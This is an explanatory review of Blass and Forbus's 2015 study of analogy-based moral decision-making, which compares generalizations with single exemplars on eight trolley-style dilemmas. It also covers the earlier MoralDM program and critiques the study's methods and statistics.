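# Moral Decision-Making by Analogy: Blass and Forbus's Test of Generalizations Against Exemplars

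## The moral dilemmas and the earlier program, MoralDM

In moral decision-making by analogy, an artificial intelligence program judges a new moral dilemma by comparing it with dilemmas whose answers it already has. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, tested such a program at Northwestern University on short dilemmas that psychologists had written for human volunteers. In two of these dilemmas, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In one version, somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, somebody could throw one guest onto the bomb, killing only that guest. Both actions would result in one death instead of nine, but people generally accept throwing the bomb and reject throwing the person.

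Blass and Forbus tested whether their program does better when it compares a new dilemma with single stored cases, called exemplars, or with generalizations, which are summaries of several similar cases. Using only eight dilemmas, they found that the program did better with generalizations once it had five or more solved cases to draw on.

### Protected values and double effect

Most people seem to hold that killing a person is wrong whatever good may come of it. Psychologists call values like this, which people refuse to trade off, protected or sacred values. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) proposed that such values are absolute rules about actions, not consequences. If so, people who hold them should care less about quantities than one would expect. Someone for whom life is a protected value may see causing a hundred deaths as about as wrong as causing a thousand. In *Protected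 values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) linked these values to a preference for harm that comes from doing nothing over harm that comes from acting.

Baron and Spranca argue against modeling a protected value as having infinite worth, because people who gave life infinite worth would put all their effort into protecting it and neglect everything else, which people don't do. Dehghani (2009) repeats this argument in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, a dissertation on the program that Blass and Forbus later extended.

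A rule against killing does not by itself explain the bomb dilemmas, because throwing the bomb onto the patio also kills somebody. Blass and Forbus therefore also use the principle of double effect, an old idea from Catholic moral theology that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson brought into the modern debate. Under this principle, harm may be permissible as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not as the means of preventing it. Throwing the bomb onto the patio would save the nine even if the patio were empty. The other plan requires a body on the bomb, so the guest's death is part of how it works.

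### What the volunteers said

The eight dilemmas in the 2015 test come from Waldmann and Dieterich's *Throwing a Bomb on a Person* (2007), which has four stories in two versions each.

| Story | Acting on the threat | Acting on the victim |
|---|---|---|
| A train is about to hit a bus with 10 passengers | Divert the train to a side track, where it hits a bus with 2 passengers | Use a truck to push cars that shove a bus with 2 passengers onto the track in place of the first bus |
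| A bomb is about to kill 9 restaurant guests | Throw the bomb onto the patio, where it kills 1 guest | Throw 1 guest onto the bomb |
| A virus threatens to paralyse 4 patients | Redirect the virus through the ventilation into a room with 1 patient | Take bone marrow from 1 patient, in a procedure that paralyses the donor |
| A torpedo threatens a boat with 6 soldiers | Destroy the torpedo by remote control, which sinks a submarine with 3 soldiers | Order 3 soldiers to steer their boat into the torpedo's path |

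Fifty-six students at the University of Göttingen gave usable answers. Each saw only one kind of version, because pilot work had shown that people who see both notice the similarity and apply their verdict on one to the other. They rated whether the person in the story should act, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes). In all four stories, the ratings leaned towards acting when the action was directed at the threat and against acting when it was directed at the victim. The effect was large, at 1.71 standard deviations. Blass and Forbus take the majority's decision as the correct answer for their program. But Waldmann and Dieterich report average ratings rather than head counts, so "majority" here means the side of the scale on which the average fell.

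Waldmann and Dieterich explain the pattern by what people attend to, not by double effect. They think that people focus on whatever the action directly affects and compare what happens to it with and without the action. Someone who considers throwing the bomb focuses on the bomb, which kills nine people if left alone and one if thrown. Someone who considers throwing the guest focuses on the guest, who lives if left alone and dies if thrown, and gives less attention to the nine. Waldmann and Dieterich call this narrowing of attention intervention myopia.

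Both explanations predict the same answers to all eight dilemmas, because in these dilemmas every action on the threat harms people as a side effect and every action on the victim uses people as a means. A program that answers all eight correctly therefore provides no evidence for one explanation over the other.

Waldmann and Dieterich ran a second experiment that separates acting on a victim from using a victim as a means. They gave 123 students one of three versions of the train story, including a new one in which the side track loops back to the main line. The diverted train would still hit the ten passengers if a bus with two people in it were not in the way. Here one acts on the threat, but the two people are the means of rescue. The average rating was 4.74, almost the same as the 4.85 for the ordinary side track, while the version in which one moves the victims' bus got 3.73. The ratings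 depended on whether one acted on the threat or on the victims. Waldmann and Dieterich add that people may still object to using others as means, since acting on a victim is one way of doing that. Oddly, 3.73 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so this group did not on average reject the action that the group in the first experiment had rejected. The "wrong" verdict on that dilemma, which Blass and Forbus's program has to reproduce, therefore rests on the first experiment alone.

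Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, raise a different difficulty for double effect. They studied personal force, meaning force from the agent's own muscles that acts directly on the victim, as in a push. In one experiment, 366 people each judged one of four trolley stories. Two involved no personal force, and their ratings did not differ significantly whether the victim's death was a means (a looped track) or a side effect (the same loop with a heavy weight behind the victim to stop the trolley). In the third, the agent runs across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks someone off as a foreseen side effect. This drew no lower ratings than the first two. Only the fourth story, in which the agent deliberately pushes the person out of the way, was rated lower. When Greene and colleagues reanalysed ratings of 19 other dilemmas, the distinction between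 means and side effect did matter without personal force, but less than with it. The paper's evidence against double effect is therefore mixed. Intention may always count for something, and for much more when the agent uses personal force.

Blass and Forbus mention the criticism briefly and keep double effect as the "simplest and most comprehensive account" of the results they simulate. Their reply holds up against personal force for these dilemmas. The volunteers still rejected having a truck push cars that push a bus, and having soldiers steer their own boat under orders, although nobody moves the victims by muscular force in either case. The reply is weaker against Waldmann and Dieterich, whose explanation covers the eight dilemmas just as simply and also fits the looped track.

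### How MoralDM reached a decision

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, built MoralDM, also at Northwestern, to reproduce human judgments in such dilemmas. The experimenters first rewrite a dilemma in simplified English, and a language system turns it into statements of formal logic. Where a sentence has several possible readings, the experimenters pick one. They use the language system because researchers who write the logic by hand can shape it, even without meaning to, so that their program gets the right answer. MoralDM gets background knowledge, such as that dying is bad and saving is good, from 1.2 million facts about everyday things, drawn from a large commercial collection.

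One of their examples, from Ritov and Baron, concerns a convoy taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. A program that only counted lives would divert the convoy, but according to Dehghani, 63% of the volunteers would not.

MoralDM identifies two choices, ordering the diversion and doing nothing, and adds up the good and bad consequences of each. It then classes the difference between the two totals as close, greater or far apart. An adjustable setting determines how big a difference has to be before it counts. If a choice involves a protected value, as causing deaths does, the program changes the setting so that a difference that would otherwise have counted is classed as close. It therefore treats the two totals as nearly equal and selects the choice that does not violate the value,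 which is to do nothing. Without a protected value, the program would have classed the same difference as far apart and chosen to send the convoy to the second camp.

The program is meant to work this way, but the paper's arithmetic for the convoy does not follow from its formulas. The formula for the adjustment gives 0 where the text uses 1. Even with 1, the two totals, 900 and −900, differ by 1,800, and the formula would count them as close only if they differed by 900 or less. The program may well have returned the answer that the paper reports, but a reader cannot reproduce it from the paper.

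In Dehghani's account, the same setting also depends on whether the action is directed at a victim or at the threat. The program is less sensitive to numbers in the first case and more sensitive in the second, in line with the Göttingen ratings. MoralDM thus incorporated Waldmann and Dieterich's distinction, whereas the 2015 paper relies on double effect.

Two modules then work on the dilemma in parallel. The rule module picks the choice with the better total if no protected value is involved or if the totals still differ greatly after the adjustment. Otherwise, it picks the choice that leaves the protected value intact.

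The analogy module compares the new dilemma with every solved case in memory. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that aligns the relations in two descriptions and scores their similarity. The module ignores cases that are not similar enough and cases whose two totals compare differently (for example, far apart when the new dilemma's are close). Each remaining case counts as one vote for the choice that corresponds to its own answer. The choice with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks a tie. For the convoy, one useful precedent is a road-safety programme that saves 50 lives a year in one area and could save 200 in another if somebody moved the money. The stored answer is to leave the money where it is, which the alignment matches to doing nothing about the convoy.

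If the modules agree, MoralDM gives their answer. If only one reaches an answer, MoralDM gives that one, and if they disagree, it gives the rule module's answer. Dehghani's dissertation describes a later version in which a very close precedent can override the rules.

### The first results

In the first experiment, Dehghani and colleagues ran MoralDM on eight dilemmas taken from Waldmann and Dieterich and from Ritov and Baron. Its choices matched the volunteers' on all eight, and the rules alone would have done as well. Analogy alone solved five. It failed on the first dilemma because its memory was still empty, and on two others because no stored case had a similar enough causal structure.

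The second experiment used twelve dilemmas from Ritov and Baron. MoralDM got 11 right, while the rules alone solved 8 and analogy alone solved 11. The rules failed on a dilemma about Israeli settlements, for example, because MoralDM had no rule for inferring that the land is a sacred value for Israelis. Analogy got the right answer from similar cases, such as one about saving a nature preserve.

Dehghani and colleagues present these results as a case for combining rules with analogy. But the combination did not beat the better of the two methods in either experiment. Its benefit was to protect against relying on the worse method alone, since rules did better in one experiment and analogy in the other.

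There are also reasons to discount the score of 11 out of 12. The language system could not handle eight of the twelve dilemmas, so the researchers wrote the logic for those by hand and lost the safeguard the system was meant to provide. Blass and Forbus point to a bigger problem, which is that all their cases from psychological experiments, apart from the eight Göttingen dilemmas, have the same correct answer, "do nothing". If those cases include Ritov and Baron's twelve, a program that always recommended inaction would have scored 12.

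### From comparing every case to learning from stories

With a dozen cases in memory, comparing a new dilemma with each of them takes little computation and guarantees that the program finds the best precedent. But every new case adds another full comparison. Blass and Forbus call the procedure computationally intractable for a memory of human size, and Dehghani had already described it as inefficient and psychologically implausible. "Intractable" is a strong word for computation that grows in proportion to the number of cases. The psychological objection matters more because the program is meant to model people, who do not run through everything they know before they answer.

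People retrieve a few cases, and research on memory suggests that they retrieve mostly by surface similarity. This can mislead them in moral dilemmas. For example, the stored case that looks most like one bomb dilemma is the other bomb dilemma, which has the opposite answer. A program with quick retrieval needs some protection against this error. Blass and Forbus tried to provide it with generalizations, which are summaries of cases. Details such as the bomb and the restaurant count for less as a generalization includes more cases.

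Blass and Forbus also preferred analogy to a longer list of rules because people make moral judgments fast and often find their justifications afterwards. To them, this suggests analogy more than step-by-step deduction, although applying a familiar rule can also be fast. They think people learn moral rules from their culture, largely through stories. Children hear that killing is wrong and why, and they work out the rule by comparing stories. These rules differ between cultures. For example, many Americans see desecrating the US flag as a moral violation, unlike people elsewhere. Blass and Forbus want machines to acquire norms in the same way, and they planned to move on from laboratory dilemmas to material such as Aesop's fables.

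Blass and Forbus argue that people will trust machines with high-stakes decisions, such as driving on a highway, only if the machines learn and reason about morality as people do. Their supplement to the paper gives the example of a self-driving car that is approaching a one-lane bridge at speed when a small child runs out after a ball. The car cannot stop in time, and must either hit the child or swerve off a cliff and kill its passenger. Two sane and decent people might choose differently, and Blass and Forbus think that each person's car should follow that person's choice. One passenger may feel no duty to die for a child's carelessness, while another would rather go over the cliff than share in the child's death. They say the decision belongs to the passengers, not to the engineers who wrote the software. They make an exception for criminals and psychopaths, and they concede that a real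 manufacturer would probably just have the car brake hard, because that carries the least legal liability.

The argument gives the child no say, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the choice is a private matter for the car's owner. It also requires an ability that the 2015 experiment does not test. In the experiment, the program has to reproduce the verdict of a group of students, whereas the car in the argument would have to learn one passenger's norms, even if that passenger disagrees with the majority.

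## How the 2015 program decides a dilemma, step by step

The 2015 program receives a dilemma, looks for a similar one that has already been solved, and adopts its answer. Hand-written rules prepare the facts, as in MoralDM, but only an analogy can produce a decision. The example in this section is the dilemma in which somebody could throw a bomb onto the patio.

### Turning the story into facts

MoralDM's language system first translates the story into logic, with help from the experimenters. In an example from Dehghani, the experimenters pick the role of the word "in" from a list. Every person and event gets its own label. The throw in the bomb dilemma becomes "throw18421" to distinguish it from throws in other stories.

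Blass and Forbus then made small corrections to the logic by hand, such as adding that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers die. Readers infer this without noticing, but the program can only count deaths stated in its description. The correction seems harmless, although any editing by hand weakens the safeguard that the language system provides.

Next, a fixed set of rules derives the morally relevant facts. The rules work out whether each choice violates a protected value, how many people it affects, and whether it is an act or an omission. If an act prevents something bad, they also work out whether the harm it does is the means of prevention or a side effect. For the bomb dilemma, the result is:

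- Throwing the bomb violates a protected value, and so does doing nothing.
- Neither choice affects significantly more people than the other.
- The person choosing is directly responsible for throwing the bomb, but not for doing nothing.
- Throwing the bomb prevents a bad outcome.
- The harm from throwing the bomb is not the means of preventing that outcome.

The first two entries look odd. Psychologists describe protected values as rules about actions, yet here doing nothing violates one too, and nine deaths apparently do not count as significantly more than one. Blass and Forbus explain neither entry. The comparison of deaths may come from MoralDM, which also treated unequal totals as nearly equal when a protected value was involved. Neither entry favours one choice over the other.

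The 2015 paper does not print its rules, but Dehghani prints those of the earlier program. To detect a protected value, a rule checks what kind of event each consequence of a choice is and whom or what it affects, then looks for that pair in a list. The list pairs people with dying, forests with deforestation and factory workers with layoffs. Anyone can inspect such rules, and they give the same result every time, but they cover only what their writers thought of. For example, one of Dehghani's rules for finding the victims of an action looks for paraplegia, so it applies to the virus story and very few others.

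The program can also treat a gap in its rules as a negative fact. It marks negative facts with the term "uninferredSentence", which Dehghani describes as similar to "not". The name suggests that the program has not derived the statement, which is weaker than showing that it is false. If the rules did not identify a harm as the means of rescue, the program would probably treat that harm as a side effect.

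### The solved cases and their reasons

A solved case is the same description plus two facts that the experimenters added. The first is the decision, "you decided to throw the bomb." The second is the reason, which joins the whole list above into a single if-then statement. Roughly, in plain English, throwing the bomb is the right choice if both choices violate a protected value, neither affects significantly more people, only throwing the bomb makes you directly responsible, throwing it prevents a bad outcome, and the harm it does is not the means of preventing that outcome.

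Blass and Forbus included reasons because they wanted to simulate parents' moral stories, which usually come with an explanation. They also wanted to give the analogy programs some higher-level structure, since a reason ties separate facts together.

The program's case library never includes the solved version of the dilemma it is judging, so for the patio dilemma it can contain at most the other seven. Three of these (diverting the train, redirecting the virus and destroying the torpedo) are matches, which have the same status under double effect as the patio dilemma. The other four are confounds, which have the opposite status. The most confusing confound is throwing a guest onto the bomb.

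### Aligning two cases

All the later steps depend on the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which compares two descriptions. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015) explain in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* that SME first pairs individual statements that could correspond, then combines these pairs into larger, consistent alignments. Each item can have only one partner, and if two statements correspond, the things they are about must correspond too. SME ranks alignments that preserve connected systems of relations, such as one event causing another, above those that share only isolated features.

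Suppose SME compares the patio dilemma with the solved train case. It can pair the bomb with the train, throwing with diverting, the nine guests with the ten bus passengers, and the guest on the patio with the two passengers on the side track. The train case also contains the statement "you decided to divert the train", which has no partner in the new dilemma. SME replaces each item in that statement with its partner and gets "you decided to throw the bomb". This is a candidate inference, a statement that may hold in the new case because its counterpart holds in the old one. SME also scores the alignment, and the program divides this score by the one SME gives when it compares the new dilemma with itself.

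Psychological evidence suggests that people align situations consistently. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) cites an experiment in which people compared the Gulf War with the Second World War, taking Saddam Hussein as Hitler. Those who matched President Bush with Churchill also matched the United States with wartime Britain, while those who matched Bush with Roosevelt matched the United States with itself.

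SME can still miss a useful alignment. *SMTB* (2026), which describes a newer matcher, reports that SME's constraints and search biases ruled out some desired alignments. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out a more basic limitation, which is that SME models only the mapping and assumes somebody has already put both situations into logical form. If the description of the bomb dilemma is wrong, SME cannot correct it.

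### Merging cases into generalizations

The Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine (SAGE) builds summaries from the solved cases, taking them one at a time. It finds the stored item most similar to the new case and merges the two if SME's score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it stores the new case separately, and later cases may merge with it. Merging replaces items that correspond but differ with abstract placeholders, so the bomb and the train become something like "the threat". Each fact gets a probability equal to the share of the merged cases that contain it.

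In this illustration, which uses invented settings, SAGE merges the solved patio case with the solved train case. The fact "a bomb is present" holds in one of the two, so its probability is 1/2. "The action prevents a bad outcome" holds in both, so its probability is 1. When SAGE adds the torpedo case, the first probability falls to 1/3 and the second stays at 1. If the program ignores facts with a probability below 0.4, it still uses the bomb fact after two cases but ignores it after three. When the program judges the patio dilemma, the solved version is left out of the library, and details of the remaining stories lose probability in the same way.

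The result depends on the threshold and the cutoff, and the 2015 paper gives neither. If the threshold is too high, SAGE merges nothing and the program has only single cases to work from. If it is too low, SAGE may merge the two bomb dilemmas, whose decisions conflict. Each decision would then have a probability of 1/2, and a cutoff above that would remove both. The order of the cases can also matter, because SAGE compares each new case only with what it has already stored, so Blass and Forbus randomized the order.

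McLure and colleagues set their threshold at 0.8 in an experiment with 44 sketches of objects such as arches and bridges. Generalizations and single examples each classified 55% of the sketches correctly. Accuracy rose by seven points when the program also learned from near-misses, which are pairs of very similar examples with different labels. The two bomb dilemmas are a near-miss, but the moral program did not learn from the contrast between them.

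### Finding a precedent

To find a precedent, the program uses MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen". Forbus, Gentner and Law designed it in two stages because human memory seems to rely on different kinds of similarity at different moments. In one study they cite, people heard a story and then got a problem with an analogous solution. About 30% solved it, but 80% to 90% did when the experimenters told them to think about the story. Most people therefore remembered the story and could use it, but did not think of it without a prompt.

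The first stage imitates people's reliance on surface similarity with a quick calculation. It reduces each case to a list of numbers that reflect how often each term appears in it. To compare two cases, the program multiplies their numbers for each term and adds up the results, which gives the dot product. Gentner, in *A Comparison of ARCS and MAC/FAC*, explains that this estimates how well SME would be able to match the two cases. The real program uses relative frequencies, but invented whole numbers show the idea:

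| Case | Bomb | Throwing | Dying | Train | Dot product with the new dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New: throw the bomb onto the patio | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Solved: throw the guest onto the bomb | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 6 |
| Solved: divert the train | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 |

The wrong precedent scores highest because the calculation counts terms but ignores how they fit together, so throwing a bomb at a person counts the same as throwing a person at a bomb. Generalizations reduce this problem. Suppose that SAGE has merged the guest case with the bus and soldiers' boat cases, and that the bomb and the throw have fallen below the cutoff. The dot product then drops from 6 to 4, no higher than the train case's.

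At most three cases go on to the second stage, where SME compares each one in full with the new dilemma. This limit saves a lot of computation, because the program makes only a few SME comparisons however large its memory is, but a good precedent that ranks fourth in the first stage never reaches SME. After the comparisons, MAC/FAC returns up to three alignments, or fewer if the others score well below the best. They may all come from one case, since SME can align the same two descriptions in several ways.

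### Checking the precedent and taking over its decision

Blass and Forbus's program rejects an alignment if any of its candidate inferences contradicts a fact already stored about the new dilemma. It needs this check because an analogy can score high and still be wrong. Forbus, Gentner and Law call candidate inferences "only conjectures" that need testing by other means.

Suppose the best alignment for the patio dilemma comes from the case of the guest. SME pairs throwing the guest with throwing the bomb. The reason stored with the old case includes the fact that the harm is the means of preventing the other deaths. Applied to the new dilemma, this implies that the death on the patio is the means of saving the nine. But the rules have already recorded that it is not, so the program discards the alignment. Without this check, the program would have copied the old case's decision to do nothing.

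The program then tries the next-best alignment. If the train case comes next, nothing contradicts the record, and the program answers "you decided to throw the bomb". If every alignment fails, the program searches once more, leaving out the cases it has rejected. If that search also fails, it gives no answer.

Even a second search may not find a good precedent. With all seven single cases in the library, the first search might return three confounds, leaving one confound and three matches. If the remaining confound scores well ahead of the matches, the second search may return only that confound, and the program then stops without having retrieved any of the matches.

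The check works in any subject, because it requires only that the program hold some facts as false. But those facts must be correct. If the rules had misclassified the death on the patio as a means, the program would have rejected the train case and accepted the case of the guest. With the facts as they are, the program can give only the right answer or no answer to each of the eight dilemmas, as Blass and Forbus note. The search therefore only has to reach one case with the right double-effect status before the attempts run out.

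### What changed from MoralDM

| | MoralDM (2008) | The 2015 program |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the rules | Reach their own decision, which prevails in a disagreement | Prepare facts about the dilemma |
| Search | SME compares the dilemma with every solved case | MAC/FAC selects up to three cases, with one further search |
| Memory | Single cases | Single cases, generalizations or both |
| Choice of precedent | The answer with the most similar cases behind it | The best alignment that passes the check |
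| Test of an analogy | Both cases must have the same relation between their totals | No inference may contradict a recorded fact |
| If analogy fails | The rules can still answer | No answer |

Dehghani and colleagues already planned in 2008 to add MAC/FAC. The new test of an analogy matters more for the results. Under the old test, two dilemmas could pass if their totals compared the same way, even if only one of them used a person as a means, so MoralDM's analogy module could return wrong answers.

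Removing the rules' vote makes it easier to see what analogy contributes, but the program still relies heavily on rules. This matches the group's general approach. *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (Forbus and Hinrichs, 2017) describes a larger system in which analogy is the more basic operation, while rules handle tasks such as encoding and checking constraints.

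### How much of double effect the experimenters supplied

Many people follow the principle of double effect without being able to state it. Blass and Forbus think their program similarly follows the principle "without being given it explicitly". They are right in a narrow sense, because the program has no general rule about means and side effects. It has only particular cases and summaries of them, which it applies by aligning them with the new dilemma.

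But the experimenters supplied the parts needed to assemble the principle of double effect. Their rules classify each harm as a means or a side effect, which is the hard part of applying the principle to a new story, and their stored reasons connect that classification with a verdict. The consistency check uses the classification to remove every precedent on the wrong side of the distinction. Analogy is then used to find a precedent on the right side and apply its decision to the new choice. This is somewhat difficult when the most similar case is a confound, but far easier than discovering the principle.

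The reasons may even have helped SAGE sort the cases. The right choice is to throw in the reason for the patio case and to do nothing in the reason for the guest case. SME cannot match throwing with both throwing and doing nothing, so it should have trouble fully aligning the two reasons. Cases with the same verdict don't have this conflict, so they should score as more similar and merge more readily, partly because the experimenters had included the verdicts.

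*FAME* (2023) quotes a 1992 criticism that researchers who use SME write their descriptions so that "the common structure is immediately apparent". On this view, the people who prepare the input have mostly worked out the analogy before SME starts. The criticism applies less to the 2015 program, because its language system produced most of each story's description, but it still applies to the means-or-side-effect fact and the reasons.

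Blass and Forbus reply that the added facts did not sort the cases into categories for the program. The reasons in the two bomb dilemmas have the same structure, except that one contains the statement about means and the other contains its negation. No case has an explicit label such as "permissible under double effect", but the statement about means functions as a label because it divides the eight dilemmas exactly into the four where people favour acting and the four where they do not.

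Blass and Forbus's comparison with parents is a better defence. A child who is told why an action was wrong also gets the reason from somebody else, and still has to recognise when it applies to a new situation. The comparison supports the program as a model of moral teaching, but it does not show that the program could work out the principle from verdicts alone. Showing that would require cases without reasons, a problem closer to their later work on court cases. Blass and Forbus also suggest that a future program might learn to derive the prepared facts, including whether a harm is a means, by generalizing from examples.

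## Generalizations against exemplars: the experiment and its results

Blass and Forbus compared four ways of finding a precedent. They gave the program each of the eight Göttingen dilemmas, with solved versions of some of the other seven in its case library, and counted how often it reached the answer the volunteers favoured.

### Eight dilemmas and 1,016 trials

Blass and Forbus left out their other dilemmas partly because the right answer to all of them is "do nothing", and partly because they wanted dilemmas that are easy to confuse. Like the patio dilemma, each of the eight has three matches and four confounds among the other seven cases. One of the confounds is the other version of the same story.

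For each dilemma, Blass and Forbus built a library from every possible selection of the other seven cases, from single cases up to all seven. That makes 127 libraries per dilemma, or 1,016 trials in each of four conditions:

- **Generalizations only:** MAC/FAC searches what SAGE has made of the library.
- **Generalizations and cases:** MAC/FAC searches the same material together with the original cases.
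- **Cases only:** MAC/FAC searches the original cases.
- **Exhaustive matching:** SME compares the dilemma with every original case, and the program uses the best alignment that passes the consistency check. Blass and Forbus treat this as the best possible performance, because it cannot overlook a precedent.

An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the majority of the volunteers. The program could give only the correct answer or none, so "accuracy" means the share of trials in which it gave an answer. A score of 75% means it gave no answer in a quarter of the trials.

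### The results

The generalizations-only condition did exactly as well as exhaustive matching. With one to four cases in the library, the three conditions that used MAC/FAC did not differ significantly. With five to seven cases, the generalizations-only condition did better than the other two MAC/FAC conditions. Blass and Forbus found no significant difference between the cases-only condition and the one that used both generalizations and cases, although they had expected the combined condition to come second and cases-only to come last.

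| Condition | Accuracy with seven cases | Trials with a second search | Consistency checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizations only | 100% | 25% | Fewest, with no significant increase in larger libraries |
| Generalizations and cases | 100% | 25% | Most, increasing with library size |
| Cases only | 75% | 35% | In between, increasing with library size |
| Exhaustive matching | 100% | Does not apply | One for each stored case |

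When the program used only cases, its accuracy rose to nearly 100% with a library of four and then fell to 75% with seven. There were only eight trials with a library of seven, one for each dilemma, so 75% means the program left two dilemmas unanswered. When it used both generalizations and cases, it answered all eight, so its failures with large libraries in that condition must have come at sizes five and six.

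The combined library probably needed the most checks because it holds the same material twice. A confound can appear both as a single case and as part of a generalization, and the program has to reject each one.

### One matching case was enough

A short calculation, which is this reference's own and not Blass and Forbus's, explains the scores for generalizations only. Suppose that the program succeeds whenever its library holds at least one match. It then fails only if every case in the library is one of the four confounds. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. A library of k cases can be chosen in C(7, k) ways, and C(4, k) of these contain nothing but confounds. The expected accuracy is therefore

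1 − C(4, k) / C(7, k).

With two cases, for example, there are 21 possible libraries, and six of them consist of two confounds. The program should succeed with the other 15 (71%).

| Cases in the library | Trials per condition | Trials without a match | Calculated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| 2 | 168 | 48 | 71% |
| 3 | 280 | 32 | 89% |
| 4 | 280 | 8 | 97% |
| 5 | 168 | 0 | 100% |
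| 6 | 56 | 0 | 100% |
| 7 | 8 | 0 | 100% |

Over all 1,016 trials, these figures give a correlation of 0.40 between success and library size and 0.64 between success and the number of matches. Blass and Forbus report the same two values for generalizations only. They also report that this condition did not get significantly worse as the number of confounds grew (p = 0.08). The figures give a correlation of −0.04 between success and the number of confounds, for which a one-sided test also yields p = 0.08. Because all three results agree, the program very probably did succeed whenever a match was available.

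The program therefore improves with experience because a larger library is more likely to contain a match. Five cases guarantee a match because each dilemma has only four confounds. With six confounds, it would take seven cases. The number five results from how Blass and Forbus designed the test and is not evidence of how many stories a learner needs.

A single matching case must also have been enough for a correct answer. SAGE has nothing to merge in a library of one case, yet the generalizations-only condition still did as well as exhaustive matching, so it must also have used the cases that SAGE left unmerged. "Cases after merging" would be a more exact name for this condition. Blass and Forbus do not report how many cases SAGE merged or which ones, so it is unclear whether it formed one summary for each side of the double-effect distinction or several smaller ones.

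Every answer the program gave, in any condition, agreed with the volunteers, so the conditions differed in how reliably the program retrieved a match, not in its moral judgment. Blass (2016), in *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning*, later summarized the finding as "more human-like judgments" from generalizations. It would be more accurate to say that the program gave a human-like judgment more often when it used generalizations.

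The 2015 paper suggests that generalizations, given their high accuracy, are a "more faithful model of human moral reasoning" than single cases. But people sometimes carry their verdict on one version of a story over to the other, as in Waldmann and Dieterich's pilot work. A faithful model would presumably sometimes make the same mistake, which the consistency check prevents in all four conditions. Testing faithfulness would require comparing the program's failures with people's.

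### How confounds crowd out matches

In the cases-only condition, the program sometimes failed even though its library held a match, because both of its searches returned only confounds. In their supplement, Blass and Forbus attribute the peak in accuracy at four cases to the limit of two searches, with up to three alignments each. A library of four very probably contains a match, and two searches can cover nearly all of it. In a larger library, more confounds can rank ahead of the best match, and the program may run out of searches before reaching it.

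This explanation works only if the two failures at size seven involved searches that returned fewer than three different cases, which happens often, according to the supplement. If each search returned three different cases, two searches would cover six of the seven. Only four of the seven are confounds, so at least two of those six would be matches and the program would succeed. It can fail only if the two searches together return four cases or fewer, all of them confounds.

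The weakness of the cases-only condition therefore depends partly on the limits Blass and Forbus set. Each failed search removes at least one confound from consideration. With four confounds, a fifth search would have to find a match if there was one, so a program allowed five searches should have scored as well on single cases as on generalizations, though with more work. On these eight dilemmas, then, the advantage of generalizations is efficiency, which still matters if the aim is a program that can handle a very large memory.

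Merging cases into generalizations made false starts from misleading precedents less common but did not eliminate them. About 12% of the trials had no match in the library, so a second search could not have helped in those. Even if the program searched twice in all of them, the generalizations-only condition still first found only confounds and then recovered on the second search in at least 13% of trials, compared with at least 23% in the cases-only condition.

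Blass and Forbus think that generalizations helped because merging removed surface details such as the bomb, which left less to mislead MAC/FAC. Merging also reduces the number of items in memory, and this may have mattered just as much. If SAGE merges four confounds into one generalization, they take up one place in the search results instead of four, and the program can reject them all at once. The experiment does not separate the two effects. A further test could keep the cases unmerged but delete their surface details. If cases only then did as well as generalizations only, the number of items would not matter much.

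Blass and Forbus did not test larger libraries, but they expect that accuracy with cases only would rise steadily as the library grew, and they treat the fall after four cases as a peculiarity of this small test. They may be right if new stories bring matches that resemble the new dilemma on the surface as well. But new stories also bring new confounds, and the number of searches stays at two. By their own explanation of the fall, a library with dozens of similar-looking confounds could do worse than one with four.

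### How far the statistics go

Most of the reported p-values are very small, often below 0.0001, but they were calculated as if the trials were independent. The 1,016 trials are recombinations of eight dilemmas from four stories. If something in the description of the virus story makes its matches hard to retrieve, it can affect all 127 trials for that dilemma. Because Blass and Forbus tried every possible library, there is little doubt about the results for these eight dilemmas, but the sample for generalizing to other dilemmas is only eight, or perhaps four.

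Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary and the domain "highly restricted". They attribute the program's success with so few cases partly to its simple descriptions and ready-made rules about protected values.

Another weakness is that their main regression, a statistical model of what affects the chance of success, found only a marginal overall effect of condition (p = 0.055), although the effect depended significantly on library size. To run the regression on the large libraries, they numbered the three MAC/FAC conditions 1, 2 and 3, as if these were amounts, though they acknowledge that condition is not a quantity. Their conclusion about large libraries also rests on comparisons between pairs of conditions, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons.

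Blass and Forbus's paper and its supplement are inconsistent about which conditions differed significantly in how strongly accuracy increased with library size. The correlations were 0.40 for generalizations only, 0.32 for cases only and 0.295 for the combined condition, which used both. According to the paper, the only two conditions that did not differ significantly were generalizations only and the combined condition. According to the supplement, they were cases only and the combined condition.

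The supplement must be right, because 0.32 and 0.295 are much closer than 0.40 and 0.295. The standard test for comparing correlations gives about 0.6 for the first pair and 2.7 for the second, where values above 1.96 are significant. The paper seems to have named the wrong pair. The error doesn't affect the main finding, but someone who read only the paper would think that adding the original cases back to the generalizations made no difference to the rate of improvement.

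### The comparison with MoralDM

Blass and Forbus also report that exhaustive matching did better in their program than in MoralDM. The MoralDM figures come from the third experiment by Dehghani and colleagues, who tested MoralDM's analogy module without its rule module. They built 254 libraries from the eight dilemmas in their first experiment, one for every selection except the empty one and the full set, and tested each library on every dilemma it left out. This again comes to 1,016 trials, so the two experiments have the same design.

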